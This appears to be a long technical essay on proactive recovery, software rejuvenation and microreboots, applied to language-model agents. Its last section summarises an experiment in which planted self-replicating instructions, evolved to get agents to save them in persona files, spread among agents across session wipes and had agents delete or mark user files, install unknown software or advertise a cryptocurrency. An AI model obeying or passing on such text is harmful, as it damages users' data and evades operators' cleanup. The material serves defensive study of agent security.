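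Fast recovery matters less if the replicas have independent weaknesses. Suppose each of four replicas has a 1% chance of corruption during a given window. If those chances are independent, two or more replicas fail together with a probability of about 0.06%, so the group is about 17 times less likely to fail than a single machine. If one flaw always brings down all four, the probability is 1%, the same as for a single machine. Castro and Liskov note that when failures have a strong positive correlation, exceeding the fault limit may be no less likely than a single fault. Restarting doesn't remove the flaw, so an attacker who got in once can use the same method again after the reboot.

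They suggest making the replicas differ. Having different people administer them in different places, with different configurations, would protect against a dishonest administrator or a break-in at one site. The replicas could also run different operating systems and independently written versions of the service, to protect against a flaw in any one of them. The library they tested required every replica to run the same service code, but by 2002 they had developed an extension that removed this restriction. Another idea is to install a new, randomly altered version of the software at each recovery. They note that such alterations don't withstand attack for long, but an attacker would have only one window to defeat each version.

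Recovery cannot undo a leak of data from a corrupted replica, and replication doesn't stop malicious clients from misusing the permissions they have. All healthy replicas process a client's requests in the same way, so if a malicious client has permission to write to a shared file, it can fill the file with rubbish and every replica will store it. The replicas can reject requests from clients without permission, and operators can withdraw permission later, but voting doesn't test whether a request is sensible.

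### Attackers who slow the recovery down

Asynchronous protocols such as APSS assume no limit on message delays or on how slowly clocks may run, so an attacker can't defeat them just by causing delays. Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo (2005), in *How Resilient are Distributed f Fault/Intrusion-Tolerant Systems?*, argued that proactive recovery loses this advantage. Its guarantee depends on finishing each recovery before the attacker has taken f + 1 machines, and an asynchronous system can't ensure that any operation will finish in time. Designers can estimate how often accidental faults occur and leave a margin, but attackers can choose both their targets and when to cause a delay.

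They illustrated the point with an attack on CODEX, a system for storing secrets that renews its key shares with the APSS protocol. One adversary briefly compromises f + 1 servers, slows their clocks and cuts their connections to the other servers. A second adversary then visits the same f + 1 servers one at a time and copies their shares. Because the clocks are slow, no renewal takes place between the visits, so the shares can still be combined. The asynchronous model allows every step of this attack.

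Castro and Liskov's design resists part of this attack, because an intruder cannot slow the watchdog timer. *Proactive Resilience* (Sousa, 2007) describes the timer as keeping to its schedule but triggering a recovery that has no time limit. The reboot happens on time, but the later steps need replies from the other replicas, so an attacker can prolong the recovery by delaying those messages. This increases Tr, and therefore the window of vulnerability, while the attacker works on the remaining replicas.

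In 2000, Castro and Liskov conceded that a limit on faults per window is an assumption about time. They argued that no such system can avoid one, because corrupted replicas can destroy their data, so the system has to limit how many fail before recovery is complete. They also proposed that the other replicas, which can tell when a recovery has finished, time it and alert an administrator if it takes too long. If the replicas share a private network, they could stop accepting client requests and use that network to complete the recovery. The service would be unavailable in the meantime, but Castro and Liskov argued that this gives the attacker no advantage, because anyone able to block the recovery could block ordinary requests too.

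This answer seems to me good in principle but hard to carry out. A file server that stops is better than one that returns false data. But the window in the tests was between 1.5 and 10.5 minutes, and few administrators can read an alert and respond in that time. Castro and Liskov thought it might be possible to automate the response, but they didn't build a way to do this.

Sousa, Neves and colleagues (2006), in *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, proposed something like a permanent version of that private network. They divide the system into two parts. The ordinary part runs the service and may be asynchronous. The other part, which they call a wormhole, only recovers the machines. It consists of a small protected module in each machine, and where the modules must cooperate, a separate network connects them and delivers messages within a known time. Delays in the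 ordinary part, however long, therefore don't postpone a recovery.

If the time limits are known, designers can state when the scheme is safe. The limit on faults holds for as long as the system runs if the least time in which an attacker can bring down f + 1 machines is longer than the sum of three times: the longest time between the starts of two successive recoveries, the longest time a recovery can take, and the longest delay between the first module's start and the last one's. With recoveries every ten minutes that last up to one minute, and modules that start within a second of each other, the attacker must need more than 11 minutes and one second. The attacker's minimum time is still an estimate. Sousa's thesis treats an attacker who is faster than expected as a problem that no design can solve, though it recommends measures such as diversity to make one less likely.

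The thesis also calls for more replicas, because a replica cannot answer while it reboots. Castro and Liskov's design uses four replicas and needs answers from three. If one is corrupted and does not answer while another reboots, only two remain, and the service stops until the reboot ends. If up to k replicas recover at once, the service can count on answers from only n − f − k. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f − 2k members. Up to f of these may be faulty and at least one must be correct, so n must be at least 3f + 2k + 1. For one fault and one recovery at a time, that means six replicas. In Sousa's simulations, earlier designs with 3f + 1 replicas suffered long outages in several realistic situations, especially when recoveries were slow or the attacker was nearly as strong as the designers had assumed.

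Scheduled recovery also leaves a replica that is visibly misbehaving in place until its turn comes. In *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues let the other replicas restart it early. If f + 1 replicas report definite evidence against it, it restarts at once. If some of those reports are only suspicions, it waits for a reserved slot in the schedule, because it may be healthy and restarting it immediately could leave the service short of replicas. Requiring f + 1 reports ensures that at least one comes from a healthy replica, so corrupted replicas alone cannot force a healthy one to restart. The reserved slots lengthen the schedule. With six replicas, one fault, one recovery at a time and recoveries of one minute, a full round takes 12 minutes instead of six, so an intruder who avoids detection has about twice as long before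 the replica is restarted.

### What a group of agents lacks

Operators could fairly easily copy part of this design for language-model agents. A timer outside an agent's reach can end its session, a read-only file can supply its standing instructions, and a service can issue new credentials. The rest of the recovery relies on the other replicas, and a group of agents usually has no equivalent to them.

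One reason is that replicas vote by comparing answers for equality. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies of an agent with the same context may write different messages, and both may be acceptable. Castro and Liskov allow for small differences between replicas, such as clocks that disagree slightly when a client changes a file. The primary proposes a time, and every replica records the later of that time and one just after the latest it has already used, so all the replicas record the same value. No comparable rule can make one of several different paragraphs the correct one. Voting is more plausible for narrow decisions, such as whether to pay a particular invoice, where each copy answers yes or no.

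A second difficulty is certifying the correct state. Agents in a group usually have different jobs and keep different notes, so agent B has no copy of agent A's memory to check it against. An operator could store A's memory file on four of Castro and Liskov's replicas, which would protect the file from an intruder on one of the storage machines. But A would be a client of the storage service, and the replicas store whatever an authorised client writes, so their vote can certify only that the file contains what A wrote, not that A should have written it. In the earlier example, agent A picked up an instruction to sign its messages "marmalade". If A saves that habit to its memory file, all four replicas will record it, and if one of them later loses the line, its next recovery will fetch the line back from the others.

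Even if operators solved both problems, copies of an agent that run the same model probably share the same weaknesses. Four copies working on the same task read the same web page, and an instruction that persuades one of them may well persuade the rest. The calculation for correlated failures then applies, and four agents may be barely safer than one. Resetting them doesn't help with this, because they restart with the same weights. Using models from different developers is the closest equivalent to running different operating systems, but it helps only to the extent that text that misleads one model doesn't mislead the others. It also makes the agents' answers harder to compare word for word.

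These differences change the effect of staggering restarts. A restarted replica can safely rejoin while another is still corrupted, because it acts only on what enough of the others confirm. A restarted agent will often act on a single message, so if agents restart in turn, each one returns to neighbours that may still be infected. Restarting the whole group together would avoid this, but it would interrupt all the agents' work and leave memory files and shared documents in place.

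Sousa and colleagues' proof also assumes that the time an attacker needs to bring down another f + 1 machines doesn't depend on how many have already failed. Groups of agents are likely to violate this assumption. Infected agents can infect others, so the more of them there are, the less time the next f + 1 infections are likely to take.

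## Software rejuvenation and microreboot: restarting programs that wear out

Castro and Liskov designed their recoveries to remove intruders, but they also expected scheduled restarts to help with slow defects such as memory leaks. Programs that run continuously for weeks often slow down, lose accuracy or crash, and engineers call this gradual worsening software aging. Rejuvenation means restarting such a program on purpose before it fails. Because no attacker chooses when aging causes a failure, researchers could model aging statistically and calculate when a restart is worthwhile.

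### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. An American Patriot missile battery protecting the Dhahran air base never fired at it. According to the US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery failed because its computer had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart.

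The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment it started. To predict a Scud's position, it converted that count into seconds in 24-bit registers. Binary notation can't express one tenth exactly, just as decimal notation can't express one third, so each tick came out short by slightly less than a ten-millionth of a second. The total error grew for as long as the computer ran.

The radar tracked a missile by searching the range gate, a limited region around the missile's predicted position. A Scud flies at roughly 3,750 miles an hour, so a small timing error moves the gate a long way.

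| Hours since restart | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system stops tracking a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%. Israeli recordings had shown a 20% shift after eight hours. Since the error grows in proportion to running time, the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had run for five times as long.

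Switching a Patriot off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and set its clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift to 55 metres or less and taken up about 0.3% of the battery's operating time. The crew could have done this without understanding the binary arithmetic behind the error, but nobody told them how often it was necessary. The Patriot's designers had expected it to spend only a few hours in one place. When the Israeli recordings arrived on 11 February, Army officials assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more. They released corrected software five days later, and on 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

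### What builds up in a running program

Castelli et al. (2001) list several typical causes of software aging, including rounding errors, memory that a program reserves and never frees, threads (parallel strands of execution) that never end, file locks that are never released, corrupted data and fragmented storage. A restart clears most of these because the operating system takes back whatever the old process was holding.

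Fixing the underlying bug would be better, but operators often can't. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, point out that operators may not have the source code, and that nobody can test a complex program completely. Many failures also disappear when someone retries the operation, which makes their cause hard to find.

### Planned and unplanned downtime

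The first model of rejuvenation came from AT&T Bell Labs, where billing programs for telephone services tended to crash or hang after running for a long time. In *Software rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues proposed stopping such a program gracefully when few people were using it and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state.

In their model, a program is always in one of four states. It starts out healthy and cannot fail. After a while it becomes failure-probable, so it still works but could fail at any time. From there it either enters the failed state, and somebody has to repair it, or enters the rejuvenating state because the operator restarts it first. Repair and restart both return the program to the healthy state, and both take the service offline, but a planned restart is usually shorter and the operator can schedule it for a quiet hour.

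A cycle runs from one clean start to the next. The long-run cost of a policy is the average cost of a cycle divided by its average length:

cost per hour = (Cf × F + Cr × (1 − F)) / L

F is the probability that the program fails before its planned restart, Cf is the cost of a failure, Cr is the cost of a restart, and L is the average length of a cycle in hours.

Dohi and colleagues give a numerical example without units. If the units are taken as hours and dollars, a program stays healthy for 240 hours on average and then, if nobody restarts it, runs for another 2,160 hours on average before failing. A repair takes 36 minutes and costs $3,000, at $5,000 an hour. A restart takes 18 minutes and costs $150, at $500 an hour.

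Huang and colleagues assumed that a failure-probable program is equally likely to fail in every hour, however long it has been in that state. Under this assumption, the best policy is either never to restart the program or to restart it as soon as it becomes failure-probable. Never restarting costs $3,000 about every 2,400 hours, or $1.25 an hour. Restarting immediately costs $150 about every 240 hours, or $0.62 an hour. Restarting later costs an hourly amount between these two, because each extra hour of waiting carries the same risk.

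Immediate restarts are cheaper in this example and would remain so until a restart cost about $300. The operator has to restart the program about ten times to prevent one failure, so restarts break even at a tenth of the cost of a failure.

### Why the failure rate has to rise with age

Suppose a server crashes whenever it receives a particular malformed request, and such requests arrive at random, about once every 1,000 hours. A server that has been running for 900 hours is no more likely to crash in the next hour than one that started a minute ago, so restarting it on a schedule causes downtime without preventing crashes.

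A restart prevents failures only if an old program is more likely to fail than a fresh one. In the four-state model, this is true because a healthy program cannot fail and a failure-probable one can. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* gives a more physical reason. It proves that, in a model of a program under load, the failure rate settles at a constant value if the program releases all the resources it uses. If the program leaks some of them, the failure rate rises as the leaks accumulate.

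Infection by prompt injection behaves like aging if a reset removes it. An agent may be as likely to read a planted instruction in its first hour as in its hundredth, just as a malformed request can arrive at any time. But an infection lasts, so the longer an agent has gone without a reset, the more likely it is to be infected already.

### Finding the best interval

Dohi and colleagues drop the assumption of a constant failure rate. They use a semi-Markov process, in which the chance of leaving a state may depend on how long the program has been in it. In their example, the failure rate starts at zero when the program becomes failure-probable and then rises in proportion to time, while the average time to failure remains 2,160 hours. Their formula gives these costs:

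| Time from becoming failure-probable to the restart | Chance of failing first | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0.62 |
| 184 hours | 0.6% | $0.39 |
| 369 hours | 2.3% | $0.35 |
| 737 hours | 8.7% | $0.42 |
| Never restart | 100% | $1.25 |

The best time to restart is after 369 hours. By then, the chance of a failure in the next hour has reached about 1 in 8,000. A failure costs $2,850 more than a restart, so waiting another hour adds an expected cost of about 35 cents, which equals the policy's average hourly cost. Waiting another hour adds less than this average before 369 hours and more afterward.

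This also explains why a constant failure rate never produces a best restart time between immediately and never. The expected loss from waiting another hour would be the same at every age, so it would never cross the average. Dohi and colleagues prove that a finite best time requires a rising failure rate. Even then, the rate must start low enough that an immediate restart isn't best and rise high enough that restarting becomes worthwhile.

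The cost changes little around the best restart time. Waiting twice as long raises it by 18%, and waiting half as long raises it by 11%, so an operator can do well with a rough estimate of the best time. But the best time is sensitive to the program's reliability. If a failure-probable program ran for 480 hours on average before failing, instead of 2,160, the best time would be 30 hours instead of 369.

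In a second version of the model, Dohi and colleagues assume that a repair may get the program running again without making it as good as new, so the operator also restarts the program after every repair. This makes recovery from each failure slightly longer, and the best time to wait before a scheduled restart falls from 369 to 356 hours. If repairs take 3.3 hours instead of 36 minutes, it falls to 94 hours.

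Operators rarely know how the failure rate changes with age. Dohi and colleagues show how to estimate the best time to restart directly from observed failure times. In a simulation, the estimate fluctuated until the data included about 50 failures. The program in the example would fail about once every 100 days without restarts, so one copy would take almost 14 years to produce that many. A company running hundreds of copies could collect the data much sooner, as long as it let some of them fail.

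All these calculations assume that a restart makes the program as good as new. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) describes two kinds of restart: a cold restart, which returns the program to the healthy state, and a warm restart, which costs much less but returns it only to the failure-probable state.

### Restarting by the clock or by measurement

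Dohi and colleagues count the time to the next restart from the moment the program becomes failure-probable, assuming the operator can observe that moment. An operator who can't observe it can count from the last restart instead. *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net* (Garg, Telek and colleagues, 1995) models a server that restarts at fixed intervals. *Apparatus and methods for software rejuvenation* (1996), a published European patent application, describes software for doing this. A background process restarts any registered application that crashes or hangs, and a scheduler like Unix's cron handles the planned restarts.

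Restarting at fixed intervals would have worked well for the Patriot, because its time error depended only on how long the computer had been running. A memory leak usually depends on how many requests a program handles, so an interval that suits a quiet week may be too long for a busy one. Vaidyanathan and Trivedi (2005), in *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation*, therefore use measurements to group the workload into typical states, estimate how quickly each state uses up resources such as memory, and calculate how long each resource will last. They then use these estimates in a model to choose the restart schedule.

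People can measure only what they record, and recording has risks. American commanders in the Gulf had portable data recorders for their Patriots but didn't use them because they feared the recorders could shut the system down. The Army learned of the drift because Israeli commanders did use the recorders.

Restarting at a fixed point in the work is a third option. Garg, Huang and colleagues, in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, considered long calculations that periodically save their progress. A planned restart right after a save loses no work, while a crash loses all work since the last save.

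### Aging in programs written by language models

Recent measurements suggest that aging is still common in new software. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (Santos, Andrade and Natella, 2025) tested four small web services written by Bolt, a tool that uses a language model to write applications. The services were an image converter, a credit-card password manager, a process monitor and a tool that checked whether other services were online. The researchers sent each service requests continuously for 50 hours. Memory use rose in all four, while response times got worse in two and improved in the other two.

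Bolt wrote all four in JavaScript. In a larger study, *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) tested the same four services in three versions, written in JavaScript by Bolt, in Python by ChatGPT and in Rust by Gemini. If a program failed its functional tests, they discarded and regenerated it rather than correcting the code by hand. Each of the 12 programs then ran for 48 hours on one computer while another sent it requests. They used a statistical test to check each series of readings for a steady upward or downward trend.

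Memory use rose significantly in 11 of the 12 cases, by between 1.3 and 4.4 megabytes an hour. At the highest rate, a program would take about three months to use up 10 gigabytes, so restarting it every few weeks would be enough. Response times and throughput got worse in only some of the programs.

The researchers measured the memory use of the whole computer, so part of the growth may have come from outside the program under test. They also measured trends rather than failures, and trends alone do not give the failure rate that the cost model needs.

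Memory use grew faster in all three human-written Python programs tested for comparison than in the generated Python versions. For the image converter, it grew by 8.2 megabytes an hour in the human-written program and 3.7 in the generated one. This suggests that the problem is not specific to generated programs. It doesn't show that people write leakier code, because the human-written programs did similar jobs but were not exact equivalents.

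The most likely causes that Santos and colleagues found in the generated code were records that accumulate without limit and temporary files that the program fails to delete. Some of these records were in the program's memory, where a restart would erase them. But two of the three availability checkers kept theirs in a database, which a restart would not shrink.

### Rotating servers to limit an intruder's time

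Self-cleansing intrusion tolerance applies the same routine to security. The operator runs more servers than the service needs, and some serve users while the rest are offline. These can be virtual machines, which are simulated computers that software can create and delete. At regular intervals, a controller takes one server offline, lets it finish the requests it has accepted, and rebuilds it from a master copy. A freshly built server takes its place. As in Castro and Liskov's design, nobody has to detect an intrusion first.

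The intruder can stay on a server only while it is online. If n servers are online, m are offline and a rebuild takes R minutes, the controller can replace one server every R/m minutes, so each stays online for n × R/m minutes. With four servers online, two offline and a five-minute rebuild, each server stays online for 10 minutes. Two more spare servers would cut this to five minutes.

Such limits can defeat slow attacks. Copying a 100-gigabyte database in 10 minutes requires a connection faster than a gigabit per second, and an intruder who has to start again on another server every few minutes may never finish. But an intruder can copy a password in less than a second. Rebuilding a server also leaves the original flaw in place, so an automated break-in will work again.

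Unlike Castro and Liskov's replicas, these servers don't vote, so a compromised server can give users false answers until the controller replaces it. But they also don't have to produce identical answers, which would make the design easier to apply to language-model agents. The trusted base is the controller and the master copy, which the operator has to keep out of the servers' reach. The design works best for servers that hold no data of their own, but if an intruder changes a record in a shared database, a rebuilt server will still read the changed record.

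### Restarting one component at a time

A full restart is slow mainly because the program has to reload and reinitialise everything, including the parts that were working. In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tried restarting only the faulty component while the rest of the program kept running.

The microreboot experiments used eBid, an auction website adapted from a research program that Rice University had modelled on eBay. The site consisted of small components for tasks such as displaying an item or placing a bid. Its database held 132,000 items and 1.5 million bids. Another program imitated 500 people who searched, browsed and bid, pausing for an average of seven seconds between clicks.

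Candea and colleagues found no published study of the faults that occur in such systems, so they asked engineers in industry which were most common. They then injected 26 kinds of fault, including deadlocks (in which parts of a program wait for each other forever), endless loops, memory leaks and corrupted data. They corrupted data by deleting a value, replacing it with an impossible one, or replacing it with one that was plausible but wrong, such as another user's ID.

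A separate recovery manager tried the least disruptive remedy first, restarting only the suspected components. If the problem persisted, it restarted the web interface, then the whole application, then the server process that ran it, and finally the operating system. If none of these worked, it alerted a human administrator.

Restarting components or the web interface restored service for 17 of the 26 kinds of fault, and two others disappeared by themselves after one failed request. The remaining seven, which included damaged database tables and flipped bits in memory, needed a larger restart, a repair or a check in the data store. Candea and colleagues conclude that microreboots cure most of the failures seen in practice. This conclusion depends on how well the engineers' advice reflected real failures, which the researchers had no failure records to check.

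The two recovery methods differed greatly in overhead. In one test, researchers injected three faults ten minutes apart and let the system recover from each by either method.

| | Microreboot | Restart of the whole server process |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds for a single component | 19.1 seconds |
| Failed requests per recovery | 78 | 3,917 |

The site answered no requests during a full restart. When only the component that registered new users was microrebooted, for example, people could still search. The full restart also erased users' sessions, including the record of who had logged in, so some requests continued to fail after the server was running again.

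False alarms are tolerable when restarts lose few requests. A full restart loses as many requests as 50 microreboots, so an operator could microreboot a component 50 times, even if only one of those was needed, and lose no more requests than with one full restart. A detector could therefore be useful even if 98% of its alarms were false. Detectors for agents are poor, so a reset that caused little disruption would help by letting operators act on very weak suspicions. It wouldn't help with infections that raise no suspicion at all.

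Candea and colleagues also used microreboots for rejuvenation. They report that some of the largest American financial companies restarted their servers every day to recover leaked memory. In their own system, when less than 35% of memory was free, a monitoring service restarted one component after another until 80% was free. It recorded how much memory each restart released so that it could begin next time with the component that had released the most. In a 30-minute test with two leaking components, 1,383 requests failed, compared with 11,915 when the service restarted the whole process instead.

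### What makes a microreboot safe

An ordinary program can lose data if one of its components suddenly restarts. Candea and colleagues therefore kept all important data outside the components. eBid stored its accounts, items and bids in a database, and its images and page templates in a file system that operators could make read-only. Information about a user's current visit, such as the items selected for a bid, went into a separate session store. A restarted component could then continue from the stored data.

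This separation slows responses. When Candea and colleagues moved the session store to other machines so it would survive even a full restart, the average response time rose from 15 to 28 milliseconds. They considered this acceptable because people don't notice delays of less than about 100 milliseconds.

A second requirement is that other parts of the system can repeat a request. When a request reached a component that was restarting, eBid told the user's browser to try again in two seconds. In tests of four components, this hid roughly half of the failures from users. Waiting a fifth of a second before the restart, so the component could finish requests already under way, hid most of the rest. Repeating a request is safe only if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, as with viewing an item. If a component might already have placed a bid, the system has to cancel or compensate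 for the first attempt before it tries again.

Candea and colleagues also recommend leases, which let a component use a resource for a limited time. If the component doesn't renew the lease, the system takes the resource back. Without leases, a restart can fail to free a component's resources. In one experiment, a component opened a database connection that the server didn't know about, locked a record and shared the connection with a second component. After the first component restarted, the connection stayed open and the record stayed locked until the database's own time limit expired. Candea and colleagues also want leases on some stored data, so that the system deletes or archives the data when its lease expires.

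These conditions ensure that a restart will not lose or garble data, but they don't guarantee that it will cure the fault. *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems*, an earlier paper on the technique, makes this clear and explains that restarts often work because they discard corrupted temporary data. A recovery method that saves a program's entire state and reloads it may bring the corruption back.

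### What a cheap restart leaves behind

Microreboots cause little disruption because data is kept outside the components, but this also limits what they can clean. Candea and colleagues acknowledge that the more data designers move out of the application, "the less effective a reboot becomes at scrubbing this data". In four of the five fault tests where a restart dealt with a plausible but wrong value, the site worked again but somebody still had to correct the database by hand.

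A data store can catch some of this damage. One of the session stores gave each object a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, and discarded any object that no longer matched its checksum. This detects data that changes while in storage, but not a wrong value that a faulty component saves normally, because the store calculates the checksum from that wrong value.

Language-model agents are already structured much like eBid, since they keep their notes and task lists in files outside the session. An operator can therefore end a session and start another quickly, with little risk to anything the agent has saved. But if one of those files contains a planted instruction, this resembles a warm restart, because the infection can reappear in the new session.

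Bad data is more dangerous to an agent than to an auction website. If a faulty component of the website records the wrong price, the next component will display that price, but its program stays the same. An agent may follow a sentence in its memory file as an instruction, so corrupted storage can make a newly reset agent do much more harm than repeating a wrong fact.

Some of Candea and colleagues' precautions could still help. Operators could put leases on scheduled tasks, so that a planted task would expire after a week unless the user renewed it, but this would work only if the agent could not renew the task itself. Operators could also replace some free-text notes with fixed fields, such as an invoice number and a due date, which leave little room for an instruction. But an agent limited to fixed fields would lose much of the flexibility that makes its memory useful.

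Repeating requests is harder because an agent that restarts halfway through a job may already have sent an email or paid an invoice, and doing it again could be harmful. To continue safely, it needs a record of completed steps. That record has to be stored outside the session to survive the reset, and the next session has to read it, so the record is a carrier too.

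## Agents wiped after every meeting: the virus chain experiment

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured the spread of planted instructions among agents that repeatedly lose their conversations. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. In one of its two experiments, the virus chain, each infected agent lost its conversation and kept only its files before it met a new agent. The most successful texts were still spreading after 20 generations.

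### How the chain works

Each agent in the chain had its own sandbox and could not read another agent's files. The sandbox started with an empty memory file and a persona file copied from OpenClaw's design, and the agent could rewrite both. The harness inserted the persona file's contents into the system prompt at the start of every session. In most runs, the persona file held OpenClaw's default text, which gives general advice about autonomy and care with the user's data.

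In each session, two agents took ten turns each and could use their tools and message each other. The researchers infected the first agent by writing the planted text into its persona file. They then paired it with N healthy agents, each in a separate session. After each session, a language-model judge read the messages and any files the healthy agent had changed. It counted the agent as infected if those files reflected the planted text and would probably lead the agent to pass it on in its next session.

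Agents that had resisted dropped out. Each infected agent lost its conversations but kept its files, then met an equal share of the next N healthy agents. If N is 10 and two agents are infected, each has five meetings in the next generation. If five of those ten meetings succeed, each newly infected agent has two meetings in the generation after that. Papadopoulos and colleagues call each generation a hop. They kept N fixed because a successful text would otherwise have multiplied the number of simulations at every hop.

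The share of the N meetings that end in infection estimates p, the chance of infection per meeting. The researchers screened candidate texts with three meetings per hop over two hops, and usually checked the best ones with 20 meetings per hop over five hops. They ran the ideological texts for up to 10 hops. With 20 meetings, an observed rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate from about a third to three-quarters, so small differences between hops may be due to chance.

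Some of the planted texts promoted an ideology, such as a love of whales, moral rights for AI systems, AI supremacy over humans, or the dominance of one country. Others had agents create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, alter a programming tool so that it silently marked the user's files, delete the user's files, or install software from an unknown source. The main tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, two fast models that were fairly easy to infect.

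All four action texts spread on both models. Their average infection rate fell a little at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. It depended heavily on which file held the text:

| Where the infected agent held the text | Share of infected agents | Infected the agent it met | Failed because it did not pass the text on | Failed because the other agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
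| First agent, persona file written by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agents, persona file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agents, other files only | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent with the text in its persona file read it as part of its instructions each time it started up. An agent with the text in another file had to open that file and act on the text, and usually it didn't. This fits Xie and colleagues' distinction between text that is loaded by default and text that an agent has to fetch.

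### Why the wipe did not end the spread

The "marmalade" instruction from the earlier example would probably have disappeared at the chain's first wipe, because it includes no request to save anything. Only text that agents wrote into their files could last.

Papadopoulos and colleagues chose their texts under this condition. For all but one of the action texts, a language model (Kimi K2.5) wrote nine candidates, and the researchers scored each one in a two-hop chain with a wipe between the hops. They kept the best three, and the model read the transcripts and wrote three variations of each, for up to 14 rounds. An action text scored two points when the target agent wrote it into its persona file and 1.5 points when the agent wrote it into another file. Texts that persuaded agents only during a conversation therefore scored poorly, and the texts that remained were good at getting agents to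 write them down.

Because of this selection, texts evolved in the chain did much better there than the ideological texts the researchers had evolved for their other experiment, in which six agents worked together and were not wiped until the end. When the researchers moved the texts from that experiment into the chain, the ones about AI supremacy and German dominance failed to infect even the first agent, and the whale text rarely lasted more than a few hops. The other three lasted all 10 hops, but the agents that passed them on showed little of the ideology.

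The successful texts also reminded agents that their conversations would be wiped and presented copying the text as a way to preserve something. It's less clear that selection produced this feature. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 99% of the evolved texts, but also in 96% of the texts that Kimi K2.5 wrote on its first attempt. When the researchers removed most references to wipes from the model's instructions, the figure for new texts fell to 53%, so the model probably used these themes because its instructions had mentioned wipes.

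A more drastic wipe failed to stop the spread too. In runs of 20 hops, with 20 meetings per hop, the researchers also emptied the memory file and deleted every other file except the persona file after each session. All four action texts were still spreading at the twentieth hop. Clearing nearly everything may achieve little if the one remaining file is editable and loaded by default.

In those runs, agents sometimes changed a text before saving it, for example by softening an order or adding the name of the agent it came from. Changes to the texts about marking and deleting files soon died out, but changes to the advertisement and the installation text accumulated. The researchers then tested the surviving variants in 50 meetings each and found that some variants of those two texts infected agents more often than the originals. Self-replicating text can also arise without wipes. In *Self-Replicating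 Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues observed a natural tendency towards self-replicating prompts when language models exchanged text only with themselves or one another.

### Spread after the idea has faded

In the 10-hop runs with ideological texts, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured spread and belief separately. They counted an agent as infected if its files contained material it was likely to pass on, even if that material no longer resembled the original idea. To measure belief, they asked the infected agents ordinary-looking questions. For example, they tested for concern about AI rights by posing as a user who was about to shut down some outdated agents and wanted advice. A judge scored each answer from 0 (no sign of the ideology) to 2 (clear signs).

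For some texts the score fell from hop to hop while the infection rate held steady. A text about the rights of AI systems lost its claim about rights and became a custom of treating the next agent as a real mind and asking it to do the same. A text about American dominance began by telling agents that they depended on American technology. Several hops later, agents were passing on a document about their dependence on Linux and a common type of processor.

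The drift had two main causes. Agents, especially those running Claude Haiku 4.5, tended not to overwrite the default persona file, so the planted text blended with the file's advice about being helpful. Agents also retold the idea in their own words, and each retelling tended to make it easier for other agents to accept.

The evolutionary procedure limited this drift by including an instruction to copy at least part of the text word for word. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare the result to a quine, a program that outputs its own source code. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash often replaced their persona file with such a text. Those running Haiku more often saved it in additional files and shared these verbatim. The ideology about AI rights could spread just as well through additional files, so the low infection rate outside the persona file applies to the action texts and not to every text.

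Drift makes an infection harder to recognise. After ten hops, an operator who searched the agents' files for claims about American dominance might find none and conclude that the infection was over, although agents were still spreading an altered version. Drift may also make the infection less harmful, since agents seem to drop objectionable content, but the evidence for this comes from a small number of texts and two models.

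### How many meetings an infection needs

If each infected agent meets m healthy agents and infects each with probability p, it infects m × p agents on average. The number of infected agents grows from one generation to the next when m × p exceeds 1, so Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate that a text will tend to spread exponentially if agents meet more than 1/p others.

After the first hop, the average chance of infection in the table is about 50% (88% of 55% plus 12% of 17%), so the threshold is two meetings. If every infected agent meets three healthy ones, one infected agent leads to an average of 1.5 in the next generation, 2.25 in the one after that and about 58 in the tenth. If each meets only one, the infection usually dies out within a few generations. For agents that hold the text only outside the persona file, the chance is 17% and the threshold is about six meetings.

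If a wipe leaves the infected file in place, the agent stays infected and keeps meeting others until someone cleans its files. This puts no limit on m, so even a low p may eventually be enough for the virus to spread. A reset that also cleaned the files would limit m, and how often operators would need to reset agents depends on how quickly the agents meet.

The estimate is rough. It assumes that the agents an infected one meets are healthy, which becomes less true as the infection spreads, and that p stays the same across generations. The researchers also started all of an infected agent's meetings in a generation from the same saved files, whereas a real agent's files would change after every meeting and might fill up with other work. They warn that their error bars understate how much results at later hops could vary, because an unlucky early hop affects the later hops in its chain.

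### What reduced the spread

A short warning worked best. The researchers added a paragraph to the healthy agents' persona file explaining that some agents carried ideas designed to spread themselves, and that an agent should refuse any request to do something and pass it on. After that, none of the action texts spread. In many meetings, the warned agent instead persuaded the infected one to rewrite its persona file.

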